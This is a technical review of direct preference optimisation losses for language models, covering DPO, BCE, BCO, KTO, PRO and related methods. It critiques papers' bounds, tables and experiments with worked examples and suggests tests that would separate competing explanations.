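Mohri and Zhong first compared DPO and SA-DPO on 100 artificial pairs of near-synonyms, using Llama-3-8B and five training runs. DPO ended with a loss of 0.17 and a margin of about 1.7, and SA-DPO with a loss of 0.003 and a margin of about 6.3. They conclude that enforcing a margin on identical answers makes DPO unstable and that SA-DPO relaxes this margin. But standard DPO doesn't require a margin, and SA-DPO separated the synonyms nearly four times as far. The reported losses imply an average k of about 0.5, which can raise the gradient by at most about two-thirds at any given margin. That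 seems too little to explain such a large difference.

A second experiment compared three training losses on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, with a target margin of 1 and a deliberately small number of trainable parameters. Ranking accuracy was 71.6% with DPO's logistic loss, 94.5% with IPO's squared loss and 99.7% with a cubic hinge. Human judgements are noisy, so 99.7% would be implausible on new ones, and these figures probably measure fit to the training pairs.

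The main experiments used two larger data sets, with five runs per method. Mohri and Zhong trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Argilla DPO-Mix-7k. They split the test pairs at the median distance in meaning and also tested on the most ambiguous 20% of UltraFeedback pairs. SimPO is a variant of DPO with a fixed margin and no reference policy.

| Ranking accuracy | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
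|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, more distinct half | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| UltraFeedback, more similar half | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| UltraFeedback, most ambiguous 20% | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| Argilla, more distinct half | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Argilla, more similar half | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

SA-DPO was about two percentage points more accurate than DPO on both the more similar and the more distinct half of the test pairs, with a slightly larger gain on the distinct half. The 11-point gain on the most ambiguous pairs is hard to reconcile with these results, though it looks like the best support for the theory. If those pairs are the most similar fifth of the whole test set, they make up 40% of the more similar half. The averages then imply that DPO was 80% accurate on the rest of that half and SA-DPO 76%.

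Mohri and Zhong also compared the Qwen models' written answers on 200 prompts. An automatic judge, PairRM, preferred SA-DPO's answer to DPO's in 58.5% of cases. If there were no ties, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 65%. This is modest evidence that a variable margin improves generated text. It doesn't show that DPO is inconsistent, since a method can beat DPO on finite data even if both would reach the correct ranking with unlimited data.

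### How much near-identical answers matter

Theorem 4.3 requires every pair in the data set to consist of near-identical answers. If such pairs make up a share s of a data set, they can add at most s to the ranking error, and the bound based on log 2 still applies to the other pairs. For example, if they make up 2% of the pairs, they can add at most two percentage points of error, even if the policy ranks all of them wrongly.

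The worst case also requires annotators to agree completely about two answers that every model in the class scores almost equally. This can't happen if annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry model and the true reward function belongs to the class, because the true rewards of the two answers would then differ by less than ε and annotators would be almost evenly split. With ε at 0.01, the ranking regret from misranking the pair would be below 0.005 instead of 1. Mohri and Zhong prove that the minimisability gap of the logistic loss is zero under the same assumptions, so the lowest expected loss within the class equals the lowest that any scoring function could achieve, and the calibration bound applies to the class.

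Some pairs combine similar wording with a clear preference. A single wrong digit can spoil a mathematical solution, and Lin and Han's training pairs, which differ by as few edits as possible, are of this kind. A language model can still score the two answers differently by giving the correct digit a much higher probability than the wrong one. SA-DPO would require only a small margin on such a pair if its measure of meaning barely changed with the digit, even though the preference is clear.

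## Is the DPO loss itself a good target?

The DPO loss is a good target only under conditions that real training doesn't fully meet. The policy with the lowest DPO loss maximises reward minus the KL penalty if annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, the network can represent the best policy, and the comparisons cover the relevant answers. When one of these conditions fails, a lower DPO loss can accompany a worse policy, so a tight bound on that loss is less useful.

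### When the lowest DPO loss gives the best policy

Suppose annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model with true rewards R, and the data is unlimited. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that minimising the DPO loss then means minimising the average over compared pairs of

KL(true preference probability ‖ preference probability implied by the policy),

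with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. This average is zero only when the policy's margins equal the true reward differences on every compared pair. If the network can represent such a policy, DPO finds one.

If the comparisons also link all the answers to a prompt, directly or through other answers, the implicit reward must equal R minus a constant for that prompt. The policy is then the optimal one, by the earlier derivation of DPO. Lambert describes DPO as producing an optimal solution to the RLHF objective for the given data and β, and these are the conditions under which that is true.

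### When annotators want different things

The Bradley-Terry model assumes a single reward function. Suppose instead that 60% of users value answer A above answer B by 2 units of reward, while 40% value B above A by 4. On average, B's reward is higher by 0.4. But if each user's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with their own rewards, A wins 53.6% of comparisons, so minimising the DPO loss ranks A first.

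The loss does not show whether the learned ranking matches the ranking by average reward, because a Bradley-Terry model can fit any single preference rate perfectly. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that with two types of user, no algorithm can reliably learn the ranking by average reward without data on which annotator made which choice. Two-stage RLHF has the same problem when it is trained on the same anonymous comparisons.

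### When the network can't represent the best policy

A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so the true reward function generally isn't one of the implicit rewards the model can produce. DPO then finds the closest fit, and that fit depends on which pairs the annotators compared.

Gopalan and colleagues illustrate this with three answers, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 3, 2 and 1. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The trained policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to exp(−θ), exp(θ) and 1. Raising B's probability relative to C's therefore lowers A's. If nearly all comparisons are between B and C, DPO matches their reward difference of 1 by setting θ to 1/β, which makes A, the best answer, less likely.

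The table gives the results when β is 1.

| Policy | Probability of A | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, all pairs compared equally often | 48% | 2.17 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between B and C | 9% | 1.85 |
| Best policy of this form | 66% | 2.42 |

DPO moves θ in the wrong direction once comparisons of B against C make up more than about 65% of the data, if the rest are split equally between the other two pairs. This happens even though the annotators make no systematic errors, the data is unlimited and the optimisation is exact. The reference policy also gives every answer a substantial probability, so good coverage isn't enough to prevent it. The BCE loss has the same gradient as the DPO loss at the start of training, so it wouldn't avoid the problem either.

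Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix, AuxDPO, which adds a free offset to each answer's implicit reward. A penalty steers the offsets towards values that wouldn't change the best policy the network can represent. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO.

The theory may not explain this gain. It has an offset for every possible answer, but the practical version has offsets only for answers in the training data, which are far fewer than the network's parameters. Enforcing the constraint exactly would then usually force every offset to zero, so the gain probably depends on the penalty enforcing the constraint only loosely.

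### Learning the reward first

Two-stage RLHF can do better in the three-answer example. A reward model with a separate score for each answer would learn the true differences in reward from the same unlimited data, however unevenly the comparisons were distributed, as long as they linked all three answers. Maximising that reward minus the KL penalty would then give the policy in the table's last row.

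*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows when this advantage exists. With unlimited data, two-stage RLHF is at least as good as DPO if the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy model can't represent the optimal policy. DPO is at least as good if the policy model can represent the optimal policy but the reward model can't represent the true reward. The two methods tie if both models can represent their targets, or if neither can but both can represent exactly the same reward differences. In other cases, either method can do better.

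Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2 Large, using another model's scores as the true reward. They compared RLHF with online DPO, which collects new comparisons on the policy's own answers during training. RLHF did better when they froze half of the policy's layers, and online DPO did better when they restricted the reward model instead.

Limited data can also favour a separate reward model. A policy generates an answer one token at a time, so the implicit reward of an early token has to reflect how good the likely continuations are. This makes the function DPO must learn more complicated than the reward itself. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which the reward of the first token depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, a reward model that exploits this sparsity has a squared error on the order of k · log(d) / n, compared with d / n for DPO.

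The practical difference may be modest. Some evidence suggests that effective reward models use roughly 4% to 8% of their features. If a reward model has d = 4,096 features and uses 5% of them (k ≈ 205), then k · log(d) is about 42% of d, which gives it an advantage over DPO of about 2.4 times, ignoring unknown constants. BCO shares DPO's disadvantage because it learns the same implicit reward.

### How both answers can become less probable

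Preference data usually rates only two answers per prompt. Because the DPO loss depends only on the margin between them, the probabilities of both answers can fall while other text becomes more likely. Guo and colleagues call this likelihood underdetermination.

Their decomposition splits the loss into −m/2, which favours a wider margin, and log(2 cosh(m/2)), which penalises any difference between the rewards. They call the second part the regularizer and attribute the problem to it.

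If the regularizer covered every possible answer, it would tie the probabilities of rated answers to those of unrated ones. Guo and colleagues prove that the optimal policy, if one exists, would multiply the probabilities of all unrated answers by the same constant. It would use a larger factor for answers that usually win and a smaller one for answers that usually lose. Because unrated answers have nearly all the probability, the constant would be close to 1, so preferred answers would become more likely. Standard DPO computes the regularizer only on the two rated answers, which removes this tie to the unrated ones.

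Their method, PRO, restores it with the single combined answer described earlier, which stands for all unrated text. Its probability is almost 1 under both models, so they set its implicit reward to zero. For one pair, and apart from a constant factor, the loss is then

PRO loss = DPO loss + log(2 cosh(r_w/2)) + log(2 cosh(r_l/2)).

The two added terms grow as either reward moves away from zero. If the rewards can vary freely, a single pair's loss is lowest when the chosen answer's reward is about 0.76 and the rejected answer's is about −0.76. The DPO loss, by contrast, keeps falling as the margin widens.

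In a run with Pythia-6.9B and a β of 0.1, DPO's answers grew much longer during training while their win rate fell sharply. With PRO, answer length and win rate stayed close to their values at the first evaluation. Guo and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and reported each method's best results over five values of β.

| Benchmark | DPO | NCA | PRO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 18.36% | 17.21% | 20.21% |
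| AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | 19.80% | 13.43% | 19.56% |
| MT-Bench | 5.52 | 6.03 | 6.06 |
| IFEval | 19.22 | 26.43 | 29.02 |
| ARC | 61.77 | 58.62 | 61.26 |

PRO beat DPO clearly on instruction following (IFEval) and narrowly lost on two of the five measures.

### Does the BCE loss prevent the fall?

The BCE loss with delta at zero does restrain the level of the rewards, but only weakly while they are near zero. Lowering the chosen reward from zero to −0.5 adds only 0.28 to the loss, but with β at 0.1 it makes the chosen answer 148 times less probable than under the reference model.

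A moving-average delta removes most of this protection because it follows a decline that all the rewards share. While delta lags above the falling rewards, it pushes them back up, but this can only slow the decline until delta catches up.

PRO turns out to be closely related to BCE with delta at zero. Writing both losses in terms of cosh gives

PRO loss = BCE loss + log(2 cosh(m/2)).

In the first worked example, with rewards of 0.8 and −0.4, the BCE is 0.884 and the additional term is 0.863, for a total of 1.747. PRO's success on pairs is encouraging for plain BCE. But the additional term also limits the margin, so the results don't show that BCE alone would do as well.

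Guo and colleagues tracked the implicit rewards in their Mistral runs, though not for BCE or BCO. Under DPO, the preferred answers' rewards rose at first and then declined steadily. Under NCA and PRO, which both score rewards against a fixed zero, those rewards stayed positive throughout. But scoring each answer separately isn't enough. KTO does this too, and in the Pythia run its average answer length rose from 113.6 to 235.6 and its win rate fell by 6.64%. Guo and colleagues suggest that the cause is KTO's weak gradient on good answers with very low rewards, a problem BCE doesn't have.

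Lin and Han's comparison of a fixed delta with a moving one, described earlier, doesn't settle whether the DPO loss itself is a good target, because the chosen answers' rewards were higher with the moving delta.

### Ranking by probability

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, tested whether preference-trained models assign a higher probability to the preferred answer than to the rejected one. The ranking error used so far compares implicit rewards instead. A policy can raise the preferred answer's probability relative to the reference policy and still assign it a lower probability than the rejected answer.

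Most of the models Chen and colleagues tested ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly. On AlpacaFarm's validation data, Zephyr-7B-DPO scored 42%, or 54% after adjusting for answer length, which matters because longer answers have lower total probabilities. They calculated that perfect optimisation would typically give 99%, or 98% with the adjustment. This assumes that unanimous annotators would almost certainly agree again, which a few votes may not be enough to establish.

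Much of the shortfall comes from the reference policy. Let c be the rejected answer's log-probability minus the chosen answer's under the reference policy. The trained policy ranks the pair correctly by probability exactly when m is at least βc, or equivalently when the DPO loss is at most log(1 + exp(−βc)). With β at 0.1, the DPO loss must fall to 0.313 if c is 10, and to 0.0067 if c is 50. By the earlier convexity argument, a BCE loss below 0.948 guarantees a correct ranking in the first case, and one below 0.158 does so in the second.

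Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. When validation loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly. In response to such findings, *FocalPO* (2025) proposes a variant of DPO that concentrates on pairs the model already ranks correctly.

Later results depend heavily on the training data. Gopalan and colleagues also compared the scores that models gave to chosen and rejected answers. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on part of the RewardBench 2 benchmark, its accuracy on the rest rose 56% relative to its starting value. Training on UltraFeedback instead raised it only 14%, and lowered the accuracy of the smaller Qwen3-0.6B by 8%.

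A model that gets better at ranking answers doesn't always get better at writing them. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 judge a Pythia model's answers to 500 prompts at several points during DPO training. Ranking accuracy and win rate first rose together. Later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising and the DPO loss on test pairs kept declining.

### A looser surrogate can train a better policy

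The BCE loss can lead to a better policy than the DPO loss even when its minimum has the wrong margin. Suppose a prompt has a good answer with a true reward of 1.10, a bad one with a reward of 0, and a nonsensical one with a reward of −3. Annotators compare only the good and bad answers, and prefer the good one 75% of the time. We set β to 1. The last column shows the average reward minus the KL penalty.

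| Policy | Good | Bad | Nonsense | DPO loss | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.693 | 0.19 |
| A DPO minimiser | 67.5% | 22.5% | 10% | 0.562 | 0.32 |
| Another DPO minimiser | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.562 | −2.27 |
| BCE minimiser, delta at zero | 86% | 14% | 0% | 0.606 | 0.55 |
| Best policy | 75% | 25% | 0.3% | 0.562 | 0.59 |

The best policy has the lowest possible DPO loss, but so does every other policy that makes the good answer three times as likely as the bad one. Which of them training finds depends on the network and the optimiser. BCE makes the margin between the good and bad answers too wide, but it also lowers the probability of the nonsense. Its policy comes close to the best one despite having a higher DPO loss.

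This advantage depends on the unrated answer being bad. If its reward were +3, the BCE policy would still score 0.55, but the reference policy would score 0.79.

PRO provides some experimental evidence of the same effect. Its loss on pairs exceeds the BCE loss by at least log 2, so it is an even looser upper bound on the DPO loss, yet models trained with PRO outperformed those trained with DPO on several benchmarks.

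## Does a tighter bound train a better policy?

The experiments don't show that a tighter bound trains a better policy. Jung and colleagues found that models trained with BCO wrote better answers than those trained with plain BCE and roughly matched those trained with DPO, and they attribute the improvement to the tighter bound. But the reward shift also changes the values toward which the loss pushes the implicit rewards, and they used the same β for every method, so their results can't separate that effect from the effect of the tighter bound.

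### The training runs

Jung and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on three data sets. UltraFeedback and Capybara contain preference pairs, and Capybara's conversations are synthetic and multi-turn. HelpSteer2 contains scored answers, mostly to prompts that people had typed into a chatbot. Every model first went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trained it to reproduce the chosen answers.

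From that starting point, they trained models with DPO, KTO, plain BCE and BCO, all with β = 0.1. On the paired data, they used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and made one pass through UltraFeedback and four through Capybara, which is about a quarter as large. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with the chosen answers in the test set, and the reported win rates are averages over three random seeds.

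The comparison that bears on the bound is between BCE and BCO, because these two methods differ only in delta.

Plain BCE beat the SFT model in every setting but did worse than DPO. KTO also beat the SFT model and did worse than DPO in most settings. Adding the shift improved BCE notably and brought it level with DPO in most cases. BCO beat DPO for the two larger models on UltraFeedback, but the difference was not statistically significant.

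With only three runs per method, a difference has to exceed about 2.3 times the standard deviation between seeds to reach the 5% level in a standard t-test. A result "on par with DPO" therefore rules out large differences but not small ones.

The number of training steps is also uncertain, because Jung and colleagues give a batch size for SFT but not for preference training. If a batch held as many pairs for DPO as single answers for BCO, BCO made twice as many updates as DPO. That would affect the comparison of BCO with DPO but not with BCE.

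### What the error-term curve measures

As evidence that the shift tightens the bound, Jung and colleagues plot the error term during training for Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback. BCO's error term is smaller than BCE's. In the notation used earlier for the gap, where c is the midpoint minus delta and m is the margin, the error term for one pair is

2 cosh(c) · exp(−m/2).

The error term can therefore be small because delta is close to the midpoint or because the margin is wide. With delta exactly at the midpoint, a policy with a margin of 1 has an error term of 1.21, while a policy with a margin of 2 has an error term of 0.74. The two curves in the plot come from different policies as well as different values of delta, so a wider margin under BCO could explain part of the difference. Computing the error term of a single policy with both values of delta would isolate the effect of delta.

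No figure in the paper shows the gap itself, or the DPO loss of the policies that BCE and BCO produced. The missing DPO loss matters more, because if tightness explains the results, the shift should lower the DPO loss, and the lower loss should lead to better answers. The paper measures a proxy for the gap and the win rates, but not the DPO loss that would link them. Calculating that loss requires only the implicit rewards of the two answers in each pair, which the training program computes anyway.

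Tightness alone also can't change what a policy learns. Adding 5 to the BCE loss makes the bound much looser but leaves every gradient unchanged, so training would produce the same model. The gap between the two losses affects training only through its gradient. BCO's shift changes that gradient because it moves the point towards which the loss pulls the midpoint of each pair's rewards. An explanation of BCO's advantage therefore has to start from that pull rather than from the size of the gap.

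### Two methods with a reference point at zero

Plain BCE pulls every midpoint towards zero, BCO barely resists a decline that all pairs share, and DPO doesn't pull on the midpoint.

KTO resembles plain BCE in this respect because its reference point, z_ref, collapses to zero. Jung and colleagues plot the collapse for a Llama-3.1-8B run on Capybara and report that it happened consistently.

The average length of the answers, in tokens, divides the four methods in the same way.

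| Method | Reference point | Llama-3.2-3B, UltraFeedback | Llama-3.2-3B, Capybara | Qwen2.5-3B, UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-3B, Capybara |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCE | Zero | 283 | 324 | 310 | 331 |
| KTO | Zero after the collapse | 298 | 323 | 317 | 345 |
| DPO | None | 326 | 387 | 325 | 375 |
| BCO | Follows the rewards | 333 | 417 | 337 | 398 |

KTO's loss is not an upper bound on the DPO loss, so the tightness of a bound can't explain why KTO did worse than DPO. A reference point stuck at zero, however, could explain the results of both KTO and BCE.

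Answer length may also explain BCO's advantage over BCE. BCO's answers were 9% to 29% longer, and Jung and colleagues note that length rose roughly in proportion to performance. They told GPT-4o to ignore length when judging, but language models often favour longer answers, and the win rates on these data sets are not corrected for this bias.

### How far did the policies move?

In the earlier plot of estimated KL divergence, BCO ended near DPO and plain BCE ended lower. KTO also levelled off at a low value. Jung and colleagues conjecture that BCO's shift reduces the error term, making the model more like one trained with DPO, whereas BCE without a shift stays close to the reference model.

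The same plot also supports another explanation, that at a β of 0.1 the methods with a reference point at zero may have moved too little from the SFT model. A policy that has barely moved from that model can't be much better than it, so a lower β might have helped BCE as much as the shift did.

However, the estimate is a poor measure of distance. It relies on the earlier result that the average implicit reward of answers sampled from the reference policy equals −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π). In place of such samples, the paper's appendix uses the chosen and rejected answers in the data set, which gives

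estimated KL = −(mean midpoint) / β.

On paired data, BCO's delta is a moving average of this same mean midpoint, so BCO's KL curve is a plot of its delta, up to a constant factor and some smoothing. The low curve for BCE shows that its midpoints stayed near zero, which the BCE loss directly rewards.

A policy can move far from the reference policy without changing this estimate. If the chosen answer has a reward of 3 and the rejected answer a reward of −3, the estimate is zero, even though with β at 0.1 the chosen answer's log-probability has risen by 30 and the rejected answer's has fallen by 30. In the first worked example, with rewards of 0.8 and −0.4, the estimate is −2, although a KL divergence can't be negative. The approximation would be better if both answers were typical of the reference policy, but SFT trained that policy on the chosen answers only.

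Lin and Han's comparison, described earlier, gives some independent evidence that a moving delta lets the policy travel further. Neither experiment shows whether the extra distance caused the better answers.

### HelpSteer2 changes the labels as well as the loss

BCO's clearest wins over DPO came on HelpSteer2, where it did better with all four models. KTO beat DPO only with the two small models. These runs used seven passes through the data at a constant learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷.

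Jung and colleagues trained DPO on 7,221 pairs, using the answer with the higher helpfulness score as the chosen one. For BCO and KTO, they labeled the same answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down, giving a thumbs-up only to answers that scored 4.

The two sets of labels differ for some answers. If the answers to a prompt score 3 and 1, DPO trains the model to prefer the first, while BCO treats both as bad. By the earlier counts, this affects about 1,640 pairs, or 23%. In the other 77%, the better answer scored 4 and both methods favour it.

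BCO's labels therefore mark an answer rated 3 as not good enough even when the alternative was worse, which DPO's preference pairs don't do. This stricter standard could improve the model's answers, though the labels no longer distinguish a 3 from a 1, as DPO's pairs can. The result supports the paper's practical claim that developers can convert graded ratings directly into thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels and get a good model. It doesn't test the bound, which compares two losses on identical pairs.

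A fairer test would train both methods on the 5,580 or so pairs that contain one answer of each kind. Giving BCO the chosen and rejected labels for all 7,221 pairs would also work. If BCO's lead disappeared in either test, the difference in labels would be the likely cause of the original lead.

The comparison with KTO on this data set is also problematic because the two methods may have weighted the classes differently. If the weight of 1.58 mentioned earlier applied to the thumbs-down answers, it raised their share of the total weight from 61% to 71% for KTO, while oversampling balanced the classes for BCO.

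### Results on public benchmarks

Jung and colleagues also trained two instruction-tuned models, again on HelpSteer2, and tested them on three public benchmarks. The table shows results for two of the benchmarks. Arena-Hard measures the win rate against an older version of GPT-4, with 95% intervals of about ±2 points for the Llama models. AlpacaEval adjusts its win rate for response length.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: Arena-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B: AlpacaEval | Llama-3.1-8B: tokens per answer | Qwen2.5-7B: Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B: AlpacaEval |
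|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 26.9 | 20.9 | 830 | 47.7 | 31.4 |
| DPO | 29.5 | 26.0 | 746 | 47.8 | 31.0 |
| IPO | 20.4 | 30.3 | 432 | 50.2 | 33.0 |
| KTO | 27.8 | 23.4 | 707 | 47.8 | 28.3 |
| NCA | 29.6 | 25.6 | 728 | 49.0 | 30.2 |
| BCO | 31.4 | 28.6 | 762 | 50.6 | 30.5 |

BCO has the highest Arena-Hard score for both models, but for Llama its lead over DPO is within the margin of error. If we treat the two intervals as independent, the lead is 1.9 ± 3.0 points. Its lead over KTO is 3.6 ± 2.9 points, so that difference is probably real.

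On AlpacaEval, BCO beat DPO by 2.6 points with Llama, well beyond the variation between seeds, but scored slightly below DPO with Qwen, where both scored below the model they started from. IPO led on AlpacaEval with both models, yet had by far the lowest Arena-Hard score with Llama, where its answers were just over half as long as DPO's. On MT-Bench, the third benchmark, BCO led with Qwen and tied NCA for first place with Llama.

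These results don't include plain BCE, so they show that BCO is competitive but don't measure the effect of the shift. The difference in labels affects them too.

### Comparisons with β tuned for each loss

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared pairwise and pointwise losses more carefully in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They tried at least six values of β for each of eight losses, usually with several learning rates, and compared the best results. The eight don't include BCO or KTO, but three of them are similar to the losses discussed here.

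ORPO and ASFT, in the form that Gorbatovski and colleagues tested, are the DPO and BCE losses with a different score in place of the log-ratio. That score is the log-odds log[p / (1 − p)], where p is the probability of the answer, normalised for length. The lemma about sigmoids holds for any two numbers, so the ASFT loss is always larger than the ORPO loss. For a β of 1, Gorbatovski and colleagues derive the difference exactly. Writing p_w and p_l for the chosen and rejected answers, it is

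−log[p_w(1 − p_l) + p_l(1 − p_w)].

This is the gap from the earlier proof by probability, −log P(exactly one good), where p is the probability that an answer is good. Like Jung and colleagues, they also infer that minimising the upper bound automatically minimises the other loss, but the two-answer example shows that it doesn't.

The third related loss is APO-Zero. For one pair it equals −sigmoid(a) + sigmoid(b), which is the KTO loss minus 1 when KTO's weights are equal and z_ref is zero. The constant doesn't affect training, so equally weighted KTO in effect becomes APO-Zero when z_ref collapses to zero.

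The table shows tuned results for two tasks. In the first, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on UltraFeedback and scored by its Arena-Hard win rate. In the second, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with reference ones.

| Loss | Type | Arena-Hard, 8B | Best β, 8B | Summary win rate, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 19.0 | 0.003 | 91.2 |
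| IPO | Pairwise | 19.1 | 0.001 | 91.4 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 21.5 | 1.0 | 91.6 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 20.9 | 0.5 | 90.2 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 17.3 | 0.003 | 92.6 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 15.1 | 0.0003 | 91.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 15.2 | 0.0003 | 91.4 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 13.5 | 0.1 | 87.2 |

Every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one on both the 8B model and a 7B Mistral model. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight losses into two groups of four, the division into pairwise and pointwise produced the most extreme difference on every metric for the 8B model (p = 1/70 = 0.014). On the summaries, nearly all the losses tied. A 3B Llama model gave mixed results on UltraFeedback. On math problems, which don't need a language model as a judge, pairwise losses did at least as well as pointwise ones.

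ORPO's lead over ASFT is the closest independent counterpart to DPO's lead over plain BCE. ORPO leads by 7.4 points on Arena-Hard, far more than the intervals of about 2 points. So tuning β doesn't always close the quality gap between a pairwise loss and its pointwise upper bound.

Tuning β mattered a great deal, however, and it helped the pointwise loss, ASFT, more than ORPO. Compared with a fixed β of 1, tuning raised the 8B model's length-adjusted AlpacaEval score by 8.3 points with ASFT and 3.5 with ORPO. On the summaries, the gains were 43.4 and 7.0 points, which implies that ORPO's lead shrank from about 39 points to 3. A comparison at one fixed β, like the one between BCE and BCO, can therefore greatly exaggerate the difference between two losses.

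### Was β too high in the BCO experiments?

Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO's best β was 0.003 on the 8B model, 0.01 on the 3B model with UltraFeedback, 0.005 on Mistral and 0.05 on the summaries. They also tried 0.1, the value Jung and colleagues used in all the BCO experiments, but it was never the best. Both groups studied Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, where Jung and colleagues' β was 33 times the tuned value. The best β could differ in Jung and colleagues' setup, because the two groups used different SFT data and learning rates.

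A β that is too high could make BCO look better than it is relative to DPO. If delta is near each pair's midpoint, the BCO loss at a β of 0.1 behaves like the DPO loss at 0.05, by the doubling result for pairs. BCO would then be closer to the best β, even if it is not a better loss.

A high β also exaggerates the importance of delta. Suppose both answers in a pair have lost 50 units of log-probability during training. With β at 0.1, both rewards are −5, and plain BCE pulls their midpoint back up with a strength of 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. With β at 0.003, both rewards are −0.15 and the strength is only 0.07. BCE's gradient is then nearly the same as DPO's, whether or not delta shifts the rewards, so BCO's advantage over BCE might shrink at the values of β that suit DPO.

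That prediction is uncertain, because a lower β also lets the policy drift further from the reference model. NCA's gradient should also point in nearly the same direction as DPO's when β is very small, but NCA scored 3.9 points below DPO even at its best β, 0.0003.

### Capacity as an explanation

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest a different reason for the advantage of pairwise losses. A dataset gives each prompt a bias, which is the average score over its possible answers. Training with a pointwise loss uses part of the model's limited capacity to change that average. A pairwise loss doesn't depend on the average, so more capacity is left for pairs that are hard to rank. They expect little difference when a task is so easy that the model has capacity to spare, or so hard that it can't correct the bias. This fits the ties on the summaries and the mixed results on the smaller model, although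 "easy" and "hard" are flexible enough to fit many patterns.

The wasted effort is the pull on the midpoint described earlier. BCO removes the part of the pull that all pairs share, but it still pushes a pair's midpoint down if it is above delta and up if it is below. If Gorbatovski and colleagues are right, BCO's results should fall between those of plain BCE and DPO. Jung and colleagues found them close to DPO's, which would mean the shared part of the pull mattered more than the rest in their runs.

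None of the four pointwise losses in this comparison has a moving delta, so the comparison doesn't test BCO's main idea. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) includes BCO, KTO and DPO as baselines, but the second term of its BCO formula subtracts delta where BCO adds it. This shifts the two rewards in opposite directions, so the printed loss can fall below the DPO loss. For example, when both rewards are −2 and delta is −3, the printed loss is 0.32 and the DPO loss is 0.69. The paper's KTO formula also has logarithms that KTO doesn't use. These may be misprints, but the paper's BCO and KTO results count as a replication only if the code used the correct losses.

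### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The simplest experiment is to tune β and the learning rate separately for BCE, BCO and DPO on the same pairs. If plain BCE then performed as well as the other two, the fixed β would explain its poor results.

A second approach compares policies that have moved equally far from the reference model. Gorbatovski and colleagues plot answer quality against KL divergence over many settings, measuring the divergence on model-generated answers. On their 8B model, pairwise losses reached higher quality, though the confidence intervals overlapped. The same plot for BCE and BCO could show whether both methods lie on one curve. If they do, the shift only moves the policy along that curve, and a lower β could do the same.

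The tightness and distance explanations also predict different results for a run with delta fixed at −2. At the start of training, that run's bound is looser than plain BCE's, with a gap of 1.56 instead of 0.69. But it pulls midpoints down towards −2 instead of holding them near zero, so the policy should end further from the reference. By the end, the midpoints in each run will have moved towards that run's delta, and the two bounds could be about equally tight. If the run at −2 still matched BCO and beat plain BCE, distance would be the better explanation.

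Another option is to add the pull towards zero to DPO. The BCE loss equals the DPO loss plus the gap, so a developer could set delta to zero and multiply the gap by a weight from 0 (DPO) to 1 (plain BCE). If answers became steadily worse as the weight rose, the pull would be responsible.

Cal-DPO looks like such an experiment because it adds squared penalties to a logistic loss on the margin. These penalties push the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers towards 1/(2β) and −1/(2β). At the best β on the 8B model, the targets are about 1,667 and −1,667, so the squared terms far outweigh the logistic one. Its low score is therefore little evidence of how DPO would perform with weak penalties of this kind.

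### What the TRL trainer computes

Anyone repeating the BCO experiments would probably use the trainer in TRL, so small differences between its loss and the paper's matter. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the loss function returns a separate loss for each answer, along with the rewards and delta. The documentation doesn't specify whether the trainer adds or averages these losses, so we can't safely treat a logged loss as a bound without checking the code.

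The definition of delta could matter more. Hugging Face describes it as "the moving average of all implicit rewards", whereas the paper uses the midpoint between the mean reward of the good answers and that of the bad ones. The two are equal when good and bad answers are equally common, as they are after oversampling. Suppose 90% of the answers are good, with a reward of 1, and the rest are bad, with a reward of −3. The paper's formula then gives a delta of −1, while the overall average is 0.6. If the trainer also averages the loss over all answers, the delta that minimises that loss is about −2.3, so using the overall average instead of the midpoint moves delta further from the minimum.

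The speed of the moving average also matters, but the description doesn't specify it. The paper specifies an exponential average, which gives older batches progressively less weight. If an implementation instead weighted all past batches equally, and the mean reward fell steadily from 0 to −4, delta would be only −2 at the end. The method would then behave like something between plain BCE and BCO.

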